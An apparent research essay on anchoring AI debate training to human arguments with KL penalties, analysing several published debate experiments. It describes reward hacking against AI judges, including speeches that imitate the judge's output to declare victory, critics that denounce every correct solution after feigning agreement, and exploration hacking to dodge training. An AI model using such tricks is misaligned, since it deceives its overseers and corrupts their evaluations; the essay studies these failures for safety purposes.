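Keeping only the speeches for right answers halves the data and requires questions with known answers, which QuALITY provides. It may still not teach honesty. In every remaining example, the debater defends an assigned answer that is true, so the examples fit the rule "defend the assigned answer" as well as "defend the true answer". When self-play later assigns the model a wrong answer, the model may defend it just as confidently. If it defends wrong answers badly instead, its opponent gets too little practice, as with a chatbot.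 Speeches for right answers can also be dishonest. In at least one NYU debate, the person defending the right answer lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win.

Designers who don't know the right answers could keep only the winning speeches. In the NYU debates, this would raise the proportion of speeches for right answers from 50 to 84 per cent. The other 16 per cent would be speeches that fooled a human judge, up from 8 per cent of the unfiltered data. If judges were right only 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of the winning speeches would defend wrong answers.

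Filtering by outcome also discards some good arguments. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong. Choosing the winners is also already optimisation against the judge. Keeping the winning half of the speeches can move the anchor by up to ln 2 (0.69 nats), and the KL penalty will not measure this shift.

Designers can keep all the speeches by labeling each one as defending a right or a wrong answer. They can then train one model on both kinds and choose the label when they use the model as an anchor. In their prompts, Arnesen and colleagues tell the debater which answer to defend but not whether it is right. Adding a label for whether the answer is right could keep a debater close to how people argue for right answers.

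Designers, however, want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know, so the model would have to choose its own label. When Arnesen and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model which answer it wished to defend, it chose the right one 66 per cent of the time, so about a third of its labels would be wrong. A reliable label would help most on the questions the model got wrong, because the judge was right in only 65.7 per cent of debates about them, compared with 82.5 per cent for the others.

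If training assigns sides, keeping all the speeches and labelling them where the answer is known looks better than either filter, because self-play needs a capable opponent. The designers can leave off the label where nobody knows the answer. In a design with a proposer and a critic, the two could have different anchors. The proposer's could come from speeches for right answers, and the critic's from rebuttals by both sides. These preferences rest on argument rather than experiment. Arnesen and colleagues used speeches from both sides and did not test a filter.

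### How Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters

Arnesen and colleagues published their code and most of their settings, so their 2024 run shows in detail how debate training can combine an imitation start with a KL penalty. Their models are now old, and Kenton and colleagues have since trained newer models.

The debater began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion parameters, in a version that could take in a whole story at once. The team first fine-tuned it on three kinds of text:

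- 564 speeches by people, from 97 of the NYU debates
- 2,010 speeches by GPT-4 Turbo, from 335 debates
- 1,716 general examples of following instructions, to stop the model from losing that ability

The NYU debates thus supplied 22 per cent of the debate speeches and 13 per cent of all the examples.

The judge was another version of GPT-4 Turbo. The team fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence. About 10 per cent of these verdicts were wrong, and the judge was trained on those too. It gave a probability for each answer and did not change while the debaters trained.

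The next stage was self-play. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then both gave a second speech. For one side, the team sampled two versions of every speech and continued the debate from each. Every debate therefore branched into four transcripts and gave three pairs of speeches to compare, one of openings and two of second speeches. The reward for a second speech was the judge's confidence in that side at the end of its transcript. The reward for an opening was the average over the two transcripts that followed it. One round of self-play covered both sides of 1,252 questions and produced 7,512 pairs.

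The team trained the debater on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. The standard form uses only which text was better, while the modified form also uses the difference in the judge's confidence. For speeches y₀ and y₁ with rewards r(y₀) and r(y₁), the published loss is

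loss = H( P, P_θ ) + α π(y_w)

P = σ( γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁) )

P_θ = σ( β ln( π(y₀) / τ(y₀) ) − β ln( π(y₁) / τ(y₁) ) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. P is the strength of preference implied by the judge's confidence. P_θ is the preference implied by how far the debater π has moved from the reference model τ towards each speech. H is the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, which is smallest when they are equal. y_w is the speech with the higher reward. The settings were β = 0.5, γ = 7 and α = 0.005.

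The last term is the small imitation loss. It has the wrong sign as printed, because minimising the loss would make the better speech less probable. The formula also uses the probability of a whole speech, which is so tiny that the term would have almost no effect. Presumably the intended term is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Without the imitation term, the loss reaches its minimum when the expressions inside the two σ functions are equal:

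β ln( π(y₀) / τ(y₀) ) − β ln( π(y₁) / τ(y₁) ) = γ ( r(y₀) − r(y₁) )

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the odds between the two speeches:

π(y₀) / π(y₁) = ( τ(y₀) / τ(y₁) ) × exp( 14 ( r(y₀) − r(y₁) ) )

The 14 is γ/β, or 7/0.5. If one speech earns 10 points more judge confidence than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(1.4), or about 4. A 30-point advantage multiplies them by 67. This is the general optimum for a KL penalty with a weight of 1/14. In the example of the four arguments, the plain honest argument would make up 72 per cent of speeches at that weight, and the judge exploit 14 per cent.

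The formula describes the endpoint of training, and the real run may have stopped well short of it. The loss compares only speeches that the debater wrote, so training did not directly raise the probability of arguments that never came up in self-play. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds. For the second, they generated another 7,512 pairs with the model from the first round, combined them with the earlier pairs, and trained again from the same fine-tuned starting model. They did not report how many nats the final debater had drifted.

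### Which model served as the reference

The paper doesn't make clear which model τ is. Arnesen and colleagues call it "the pre-trained policy", which could mean the chatbot before it was trained on any debates. But DPO usually uses the model that preference training starts from, which here was the fine-tuned debater.

If τ was the fine-tuned debater, the penalty discouraged drift from a mixture of human and GPT-4 debating. If τ was the original chatbot, the human speeches influenced only the debater's starting point, and the penalty pulled it back towards the chatbot's style, treating what it had learned from people as drift. In either case, τ was not a model of human argument alone.

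On either reading, the reference model stayed the same in both rounds, and the second round did not build on the first round's weights. The run therefore avoided the drift that compounds when the reference model is repeatedly updated.

### Debaters improved and consultants did not

Arnesen and colleagues tested their models on 433 questions. The fully trained debater won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the fine-tuned model it started from. In debates between two copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy rose over training by a small 4 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' rewards did not depend on which answer was correct.

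The debater's speeches also contained 96 per cent more quoted words by the end, which suggests that it won partly by showing the judge more of the story. To check whether it had just learned this judge's quirks, the team had a second judge, GPT-4o with no debate fine-tuning, score the same debaters. Their win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. The debaters had therefore not been winning through tricks that worked on only one judge, though both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

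The team trained consultants by the same method, except that each argued for one answer with no opponent.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Human speeches in the fine-tuning data | 564 of 2,574 | 458 of 2,530 |
| Penalty weight for rewards between 0 and 1 (β/γ) | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Judge accuracy over training | up 4 points | no clear change |
| Quoted material over training | up 96% | down 70% |
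| Correlation between win rates under the two judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The consultants became more persuasive to the judge used in their training, but much of this gain did not carry over to the second judge. By the end of training, 98 per cent of the material they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. The fall in how much the consultants quoted is less certain than the rise for the debaters, because the amounts varied widely.

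The consultants also had a partly human start and a KL penalty, so these cannot explain the contrast. The penalty was somewhat weaker for consultants, which may have contributed. But a 10-point advantage multiplied the odds by about 7 for a consultant and 4 for a debater, and that difference seems too small to account for results so different in kind. The simplest explanation is that debaters face an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a bare assertion looks weaker beside a rival speech with better evidence, so such tricks work less well in debate.

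Replies to the opponent seem to have mattered less than the presence of a rival speech. When the judge read speeches from two consultants side by side, it was right 75 per cent of the time, close to the 77 per cent for debates. It was also just as accurate in separate debates with only one speech per side, where nobody could reply.

### An earlier run without the gain

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) also describes training debaters through self-play on QuALITY questions, starting from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each side gave one opening statement, and the reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, measured as logits (the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities). The debaters won more often as training went on, but stronger debaters had no strong effect on a fixed judge's accuracy.

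Accuracy did rise, from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps, when Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters to predict the right answers. A judge given the same training that saw the questions without the arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the improved judge had become better at using what the debaters wrote.

The pseudocode for Radhakrishnan's run includes neither human demonstrations nor a KL penalty, but comparing the two projects can't isolate the effect of leaving these out because the projects differ in too many other ways. Radhakrishnan used a different debater, training algorithm, reward and judge, and the pseudocode may not show every part of the training. The single speech per side probably doesn't explain the different results, since Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters for one-speech debates and still saw accuracy rise with skill. The use of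 evidence may matter more, since the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant in Radhakrishnan's run, while Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled theirs.

### What the anchor cannot take credit for

Arnesen and colleagues did not repeat their run without the human speeches, with a different reference model, or without the penalty. Their 4-point gain therefore reflects the whole method, and some of it may come from parts unrelated to the anchor.

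The judge is one of those parts. In the project's earlier stage, samarnesen tried two simple tricks on an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo judge. One restated the question at the start and end of a speech, with the debater's answer as the correct one. The other ended the speech with a line that imitated the judge's output and named the debater as the winner. Each raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Neither worked on the judge after it was fine-tuned on human verdicts. Debaters in the later run faced a judge trained in much the same way, so they may have avoided such tricks because the tricks no longer worked, not because a penalty discouraged them.

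The closest thing to a run without the penalty is Arnesen and colleagues' trial of standard DPO, which they compared with their own version. Standard DPO treats the better speech in each pair as certain to be preferred, however small the difference. P is then 1, and P_θ can approach 1 only if the debater keeps moving away from the reference without limit. In the formula, γ is infinite, so the effective penalty weight β/γ is zero.

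Debaters trained with the modified loss beat those trained with standard DPO. When the reward was the logarithm of the judge's confidence, for instance, they won 67 per cent of their debates. But standard DPO also discards the size of each preference, which alone could explain the difference. The trial lasted only one round, and Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates, not the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

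## Keeping honest strategies in the search

Reinforcement learning can reward only the speeches that the debater makes during training. If the true argument on some question never comes up, the judge never scores it, and no update makes it more likely. The debater can therefore settle on bluffing even when an honest argument would have won more often.

### What sixteen samples miss

Methods such as GRPO compare several speeches for the same side of a question. A strategy with probability p appears at least once among n speeches with probability

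1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 16 speeches, a strategy with a probability of 0.3 per cent per speech has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while a strategy with a probability of 5 per cent has about a 56 per cent chance.

Training is most likely to miss rare arguments that apply to only one question. Arnesen and colleagues compared 15,024 speeches in each round of self-play, so a general habit with a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in any speech, such as checking the opponent's quotations, would have come up about 45 times per round. But they sampled only two versions of each opening speech, so an equally rare argument that worked on just one question had a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in the openings for its side.

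Groups of samples that miss a strategy can also make it rarer. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training strengthens the winning speeches it has seen, it can take probability from good speeches it hasn't. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this risk arises. Suppose that a speech wins with probability w, and that a rare strategy with probability q always wins. The chance that a group of n speeches contains both wins and losses, and so changes the model, but doesn't contain the rare strategy is

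(1 − q)ⁿ − (w − q)ⁿ − (1 − w)ⁿ

If w is 50 per cent and q is 0.3 per cent, this chance is 50 per cent for groups of two, 95 per cent for groups of 16 and 5 per cent for groups of 1,000. Groups of two are safer than groups of 16 only because half of the groups of two contain two wins or two losses, and the model learns nothing from those. Debate would mostly lose that protection if the judge gave a degree of confidence instead of a verdict, because almost every group would then contain different scores for the model to learn from.

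In a simulation with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000, Plyusov and colleagues found that training raised the total probability of correct actions at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated that probability on a few of those actions. Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which most samples succeed. With the remedy, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on eight samples per problem solved 70.3 per cent of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1 per cent without it. In a debate, the remedy would favour rare winning arguments whether or not they were honest.

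### How far training reaches beyond its start

Researchers have measured what reinforcement learning adds by giving the starting model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when both had a few attempts, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score, after subtracting losses on problems that only the starting model solved. In a smaller experiment,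 Yang found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had succeeded on it at least once.

The pattern has exceptions. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. When the trained model and its starting model each had 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved only one that the trained model did not. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more.

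Training can also reach a rare strategy through a more common one. Suppose a debater rarely both quotes a passage and explains why it refutes the opponent. If quoting alone wins slightly more debates, training first makes quotations common, and the debater then only has to learn to add the explanation. An honest strategy is harder to reach if its first step loses debates on its own, as when a debater concedes a minor point to expose a contradiction later.

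### What a human start adds

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the starting model already does, the choice of starting model matters a lot. Suppose a chatbot uses an honest strategy in 0.3 per cent of its speeches and people use it in 5 per cent of theirs. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human debates would raise the chatbot's rate to about 5 per cent. The judge would then see the strategy in more than half of all groups of 16 speeches, instead of one in twenty, and training could strengthen it if it won.

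The same method fails where people rarely give the true argument. If people give it only once in a thousand speeches, a perfect imitation of them has a 1.6 per cent chance of producing it in a group of 16 speeches. That is a third of the chatbot's chance, so starting from human imitation makes the search worse. This could happen with technical questions that most people get wrong. In the debate about a price that falls and then rises by 20 per cent, a model of ordinary argument might produce a confident claim that the two changes cancel, while a chatbot would be more likely to do the arithmetic.

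Starting debate training by imitating human arguments helps most with skills that people have and chatbots lack, such as answering the point the opponent actually made. For questions beyond most people's knowledge, designers would need demonstrations from experts or from people with AI assistance, as in Hubinger's scheme.

### The floor under a KL penalty

Unlike a human start, a KL penalty limits how rare an honest strategy can become later in training, at least in theory. The limit follows from the formula for the optimum:

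π*(x) = τ(x) exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r(x)/β) is at least 1. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the anchor's speeches, so it is at most exp(1/β). Together these give

π*(x) ≥ τ(x) exp( −1/β )

Every strategy therefore keeps at least its anchor probability times exp(−1/β). The next table shows this lower bound for an honest strategy that people use in 5 per cent of speeches.

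| β | exp(−1/β) | Guaranteed share of speeches | Chance of appearing in 16 samples at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0002% | 0.004% |

The guarantee is too weak to help the search at β = 0.1. In the run by Arnesen and colleagues, where the effective weight was 1/14, the factor is less than one in a million.

These figures describe the worst case, in which the honest strategy always loses and almost everything else always wins. If the best strategy's win rate exceeds the honest strategy's by d, the honest strategy keeps at least exp(−d/β) of its anchor probability. With a gap of 0.35 and β = 0.1, it keeps at least 3 per cent, so the strategy in the table appears in at least 0.15 per cent of speeches.

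The floor is low for anything that was rare under the anchor. *SAGE* (2026) criticises the penalty for neglecting rare solutions that would earn full reward.

Training may also fail to reach the optimum, where the floor applies. A strategy that has become much rarer than it is under the anchor gets a bonus when the debater uses it, but the debater seldom does, so the bonus seldom affects training. Calculating the divergence over every possible next token, instead of only the sampled one, can partly correct this, but only at points in the debate that the debater still reaches.

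### Penalising the loss of human arguments

Designers can instead use the KL divergence in the other direction, which averages over what the anchor does:

KL(anchor ‖ debater) = Σ τ(x) ln( τ(x) / π(x) )

Suppose a debater drops a strategy that the anchor uses in 5 per cent of speeches and uses all its other strategies proportionally more. KL(debater ‖ anchor) is then only ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, while KL(anchor ‖ debater) is infinite. *TMPO* (2026) sets out this contrast formally. If the debater instead keeps the strategy in one speech in 10,000, the first divergence is still 0.05 nats and the second is 0.26 nats.

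With this penalty, the best strategy no longer has an exponential form. Setting the derivative of the payoff equal for all speeches gives

π(x) = β τ(x) / ( λ − r(x) )

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* notes that λ must be larger than the highest reward. It also can't exceed 1 + β when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise every probability would be smaller than the anchor's and the total would fall below one. The floor is therefore

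π(x) ≥ τ(x) β / (1 + β)

At β = 0.1, every strategy keeps at least 1/11 of its anchor probability, compared with 1/22,000 under the usual penalty. A strategy with an anchor probability of 5 per cent would therefore appear in at least 7 per cent of groups of 16.

*EMA Policy Gradient* also shows that this objective splits into the expected reward and an imitation term, which rewards the debater for giving high probability to the anchor's speeches. Continuing to train with an imitation loss on human speeches applies the same penalty, but uses those speeches instead of the anchor model.

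Raising the minimum probability of human arguments does little to stop the debater from using exploits. The table below shows the effect of both penalties on the earlier four-argument example. "Usual" means KL(debater ‖ anchor) and "reversed" means KL(anchor ‖ debater).

| Argument | Anchor | Usual, β = 0.05 | Reversed, β = 0.05 | Usual, β = 0.02 | Reversed, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest argument | 70% | 31% | 10% | 0.002% | 4% |
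| Plausible falsehood | 29.8% | 2% | 3% | under 0.001% | 1% |
| Correct but unfamiliar argument | 0.1% | 18% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.04% |
| Judge exploit | 0.1% | 49% | 87% | 92% | 95% |

At β = 0.02, the reversed penalty keeps the plain honest argument in 4 per cent of speeches, so it appears in about half of all groups of 16 speeches, compared with about one group in 4,000 under the usual penalty. If the judge later learned to reject the exploit, a debater trained with the reversed penalty could recover quickly. But at β = 0.05, the exploit appears in 87 per cent of speeches under the reversed penalty, compared with 49 per cent under the usual one, because the reversed penalty, like an imitation loss, penalises strange speeches only indirectly. It also leaves the correct but unfamiliar argument as rare as it was under the anchor.

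Designers could use the usual KL penalty to discourage strange speeches and add a small imitation loss to keep common human arguments in the search.

Experimental results conflict on which direction works better. In mathematics training, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* got better results from the usual direction and suggests that the reversed one kept the model's choices too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, but its reference was an adjusted version of the current model. The usual penalty forced the model to imitate that imperfect reference closely, while the reversed one only stopped it from discarding plausible words.

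*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared both directions of KL divergence on problems with many correct solutions. Each direction either reduced the success rate or moved the model further from the reference model's mix of correct solutions than the paper's own method did. The researchers knew which solutions were correct, but designers of a debate usually don't.

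Designers who put the K3 estimate in the loss are already using the reversed direction, perhaps unintentionally. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) calls this effect incidental and warns that it doesn't generally behave well, especially when drift is large.

### AlphaStar's human anchor

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, is the best-known competitive test of starting from human imitation and penalizing departures from it throughout training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained its imitation model on 971,000 recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

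AlphaStar's developers explain the need for human data with an example. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, until it also learns to use them. That takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce. *SCC* (2020), by another StarCraft team, makes the same point, describing the human strategies that AlphaStar learned by imitation as extremely hard for reinforcement learning to find from scratch.

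Vinyals and colleagues tested each use of human data in a simplified setting with one map, one pairing of sides and limited training. The ratings use the Elo scale, also used in chess, with a program that never acts rated zero.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Self-play from a human start | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards the imitation model | 1,400 |
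| The same, with rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

In this test, the agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which rated 418. Self-play from a human start rated only 84 points above imitation alone, which on the usual Elo formula means winning about 62 per cent of games against it. Adding the penalty, which kept the agent close to human play, raised its rating by another 380 points, or about 90 per cent of games won against the version without it.

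For some games, Vinyals and colleagues rewarded the agent for making buildings and units in the same order as in a human game. Designers of a debate could similarly give the debater an outline from a human debate and reward it for developing that line of argument. This would put human strategies into the sample without relying on chance.

*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a penalty that was not based on human behaviour. Drones with no penalty for departing from their original flying skills won almost no games against the earlier version of their team. A small penalty raised their win rate above 50 per cent, but a penalty a hundred times larger made performance collapse.

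These results are evidence that anchoring helps search, but fixed rules decide who wins in both games, rather than a fallible judge. AlphaStar also had about 6,000 times as many human games as the NYU project had debates.

### Whether a human start washes out

The order of turns and the judge's criteria determine which strategies earn reward, and so which stable outcomes are possible. Starting from a model that imitates human debaters influences which of those outcomes a run reaches, but this influence may disappear if training lasts long enough. If it does, designers should focus on the rules of the debate instead of on human demonstrations.

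A simple model of training without a penalty supports this argument. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every speech by exp(0.1 r(x)) before rescaling. The effect builds up as it does with repeated anchor resets, so after t updates the debater's strategy is proportional to

τ(x) exp( 0.1 t r(x) )

where τ is now the starting model. Raising an honest strategy from 0.3 to 5 per cent makes it about 17 times as common relative to an exploit. If the exploit's win rate is 0.35 higher, about 80 updates cancel that advantage. The start contributes a fixed amount, while the effect of the reward keeps growing.

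Real training differs from this model because it updates on samples, so if the honest strategy is never sampled, a better start could have changed the result permanently. The opponent changes too, so the start may determine what each debater learns to expect. Debaters who check quotations from the beginning might make fabrication a losing strategy before anyone becomes good at it. Yang's results suggest that many current training runs stay close to what their starting models could already do. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also cites findings that this kind of training works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, which also suggests that starting models continue to matter.

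A KL penalty that stays in force preserves the anchor's influence however long training lasts, because the anchor appears in the formula for the optimum. The penalty does not preserve the starting model's influence, so human influence lasts only if the anchor is also trained on human data, as it was for AlphaStar.

Even if a KL penalty's influence lasts throughout training, it may be too weak to matter when the penalty's coefficient, β, is small. Designers also can't assume that their training method includes the penalty. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) notes that DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, removes it to allow larger updates.

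### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

A debater's win rate may stop rising because the debater has found the best strategy or because it has stopped trying new ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that developers need an exploration guarantee to tell these apart, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing high rewards from strategies they haven't explored.

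Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported initial evidence that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in standard reinforcement learning.

An anchor doesn't prevent a debater from deliberately avoiding a strategy. The probability floor applies only to a debater that maximises its penalised reward, which this one does not. The usual penalty also puts little pressure on it to stop. If the anchor uses a strategy with a probability of 5 per cent, never using it adds 0.05 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty worth 0.005 of a win at β = 0.1. The debater also never receives the reward that would reinforce the strategy, because it never uses it.

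A continuing imitation loss does better, because it trains the debater on human speeches that use the strategy even if the debater never uses it in its own speeches. But the debater might learn to predict such speeches in human transcripts and still avoid the strategy in self-play. The loss also can't train the debater on strategies that are missing from the human material, and a debater more capable than people could have many such strategies available.

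A trusted anchor can at least provide a check on exploration. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best one to estimate how much reward exploration could bring. In a debate, designers could have a human anchor write many speeches at the same point and have the judge score them. If the best one regularly beats the debater's own speech, the debater is missing a better strategy. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a strategy at least once, designers would need 59 samples if its probability is 5 per cent and about 1,000 if it is 0.3 per cent. A debater that passed this check would have matched the anchor's best sampled speeches, but it might still be avoiding a better strategy.

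Buhl and colleagues also suggest training one debater further while the other's strategy stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, they count that as evidence against exploration hacking. However, a debater that avoided a strategy in the original run could keep avoiding it during the extra training. Their other ideas include models that predict the rewards of further exploration and methods that examine a model's internal workings, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

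They add that such a guarantee is much more useful when developers trust the reward, because a thorough search finds the judge's weaknesses as well as the honest arguments.

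## Checking that the judge can still assess the arguments

A thorough search for arguments helps only if the judge rewards the right ones. Designers can test a judge on human debates before training begins, and the test conditions remain similar to those in training if the AI debaters argue much as the humans did. This is the main reason to expect that keeping debaters close to human argument will keep verdicts accurate.

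Arnesen and colleagues trained a calibrated judge, meaning that answers it rates as 80 per cent likely to be right are right about 80 per cent of the time. But this calibration is only known to hold for the kinds of debate it was measured on, and the judge may be far too confident about speeches unlike those.

### What closeness to human debate guarantees

Suppose the judge picks the wrong winner in 10 per cent of debates between two copies of the anchor. After training, the debaters have drifted and the judge's error rate is e. Their combined drift over a whole debate must then be at least

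e ln( e / 0.1 ) + (1 − e) ln( (1 − e) / 0.9 )

The KL divergence between the judge's new and old error rates can't exceed the divergence between the new and old debates. If the judge was originally wrong in 10 per cent of debates, an error rate of 20 per cent requires the debates to diverge by at least 0.04 nats, and one of 50 per cent requires at least 0.5 nats. At 2.3 nats, which is ln(1/0.1), the judge could be wrong every time, because the debaters could confine themselves to the debates that it already got wrong.

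Closeness to human debate therefore guarantees accurate verdicts only when the drift is tiny. In the four-argument example, the best strategy at β = 0.05 drifts 3.7 nats. The judge may still do well at that distance, but only if the debaters don't use their freedom to exploit its mistakes, which has to be tested by experiment.

### A critic that condemns correct answers

Two experiments from 2026 trained a proposer and a critic together and tracked the judge's performance. In one, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight chatbot Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both roles on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. Kenton and colleagues discuss this experiment alongside their own.

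The team tried two protocols. In the short one, the proposer offered a solution and the critic attacked it. The long one added a reply from the proposer and a final speech from the critic. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the correct answers.

The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the small judge, both debate protocols did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. But after the first 50 steps of the long protocol, the judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the long protocol, it would first say that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could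 no longer reply.

A stronger judge, the same Qwen model that the debaters started from, also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, though the change was slower and smaller. These results come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already largely mastered the dataset, and they think the team limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason.

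The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected most of its correct work. The training method compared eight attempts at each question and rewarded those that did better than average, so the proposer could learn from a small difference in acceptance rates. Presumably the judge still accepted correct solutions slightly more often than wrong ones.

A KL penalty would make such a small difference much less useful. Suppose the judge accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(0.08/0.1), or about 2. If the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones, the multiplier would be exp(0.6/0.1), or about 400. A hacked judge therefore harms an anchored proposer more than an unanchored one, which could in principle learn to give correct solutions from any difference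 in acceptance rates.

### A critic under a word limit

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder questions and got a better result. The proposer and critic both used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the questions alone, and the debaters' model started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic had a word limit.

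| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Proposer and judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Proposer, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Proposer rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several answers to the same question as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training with a critic, whereas without one it fell while the reward kept rising. Designers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

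To measure judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they have no relation to it. Accuracy can be high even when the judge can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If three-quarters of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 95 per cent of solutions regardless of correctness, it is right 72.5 per cent of the time, but its coefficient is 0. The coefficient declined steadily in training without a critic and held up much longer with one.

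The proposer that trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained them 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A proposer that faced a critic didn't insert such comments late in training, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

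The critic found skipped steps and unjustified claims in the proposer's solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. In some runs the critic was told to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while in others it was told to make the best case against every solution. Training produced the same adversarial behaviour under both instructions.

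A further experiment suggests why bluffing might be easier to learn than honest criticism. The team used known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. It learned reasonably well to classify solutions as correct or incorrect when rewarded just for that, so its trouble was in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or the judge too reluctant to change its first assessment.

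The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, accuracy collapsed during training, as Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post.

Kenton and colleagues say only that they used a proprietary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Wells and colleagues describe a standard policy-gradient method. Neither team says whether it used a KL penalty, and neither describes starting from human debates. The two experiments therefore show what a KL penalty or an imitation start would need to prevent, but not whether either would succeed.

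### Exploits that need little drift

A KL penalty may not stop the kind of critic that both teams observed, even though people seldom argue in capital letters, because the penalty for adopting a style can be small. If one human speech in a hundred bullies the judge, a critic that always does so drifts by 4.6 nats, as in the earlier example, and almost all of this drift comes from the opening words. Once a speech has begun "This answer is a DISGRACE", the anchor also assigns a high probability to more abuse, so the rest of the speech adds almost nothing. In a longer debate, the critic's second speech may add almost no drift either, because the anchor conditions on the first.

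A good refutation can incur a larger deduction than hectoring. If it needs ten steps, and the anchor would make the right move 30 per cent of the time at each one, a critic that reliably makes all ten moves drifts from the anchor by 10 × ln(1/0.3), or about 12 nats. At β = 0.1, the deduction is 1.2, which is more than the reward for a win, compared with 0.46 for hectoring.

In the invented debate about prices, abuse raised the critic's average reward by 0.5. The formula for the optimum gives the share of speeches in which an anchored critic would use it:

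| Penalty weight β | Hectoring in 1 in 100 anchor speeches | Hectoring in 1 in 10,000 anchor speeches |
|---|---|---|
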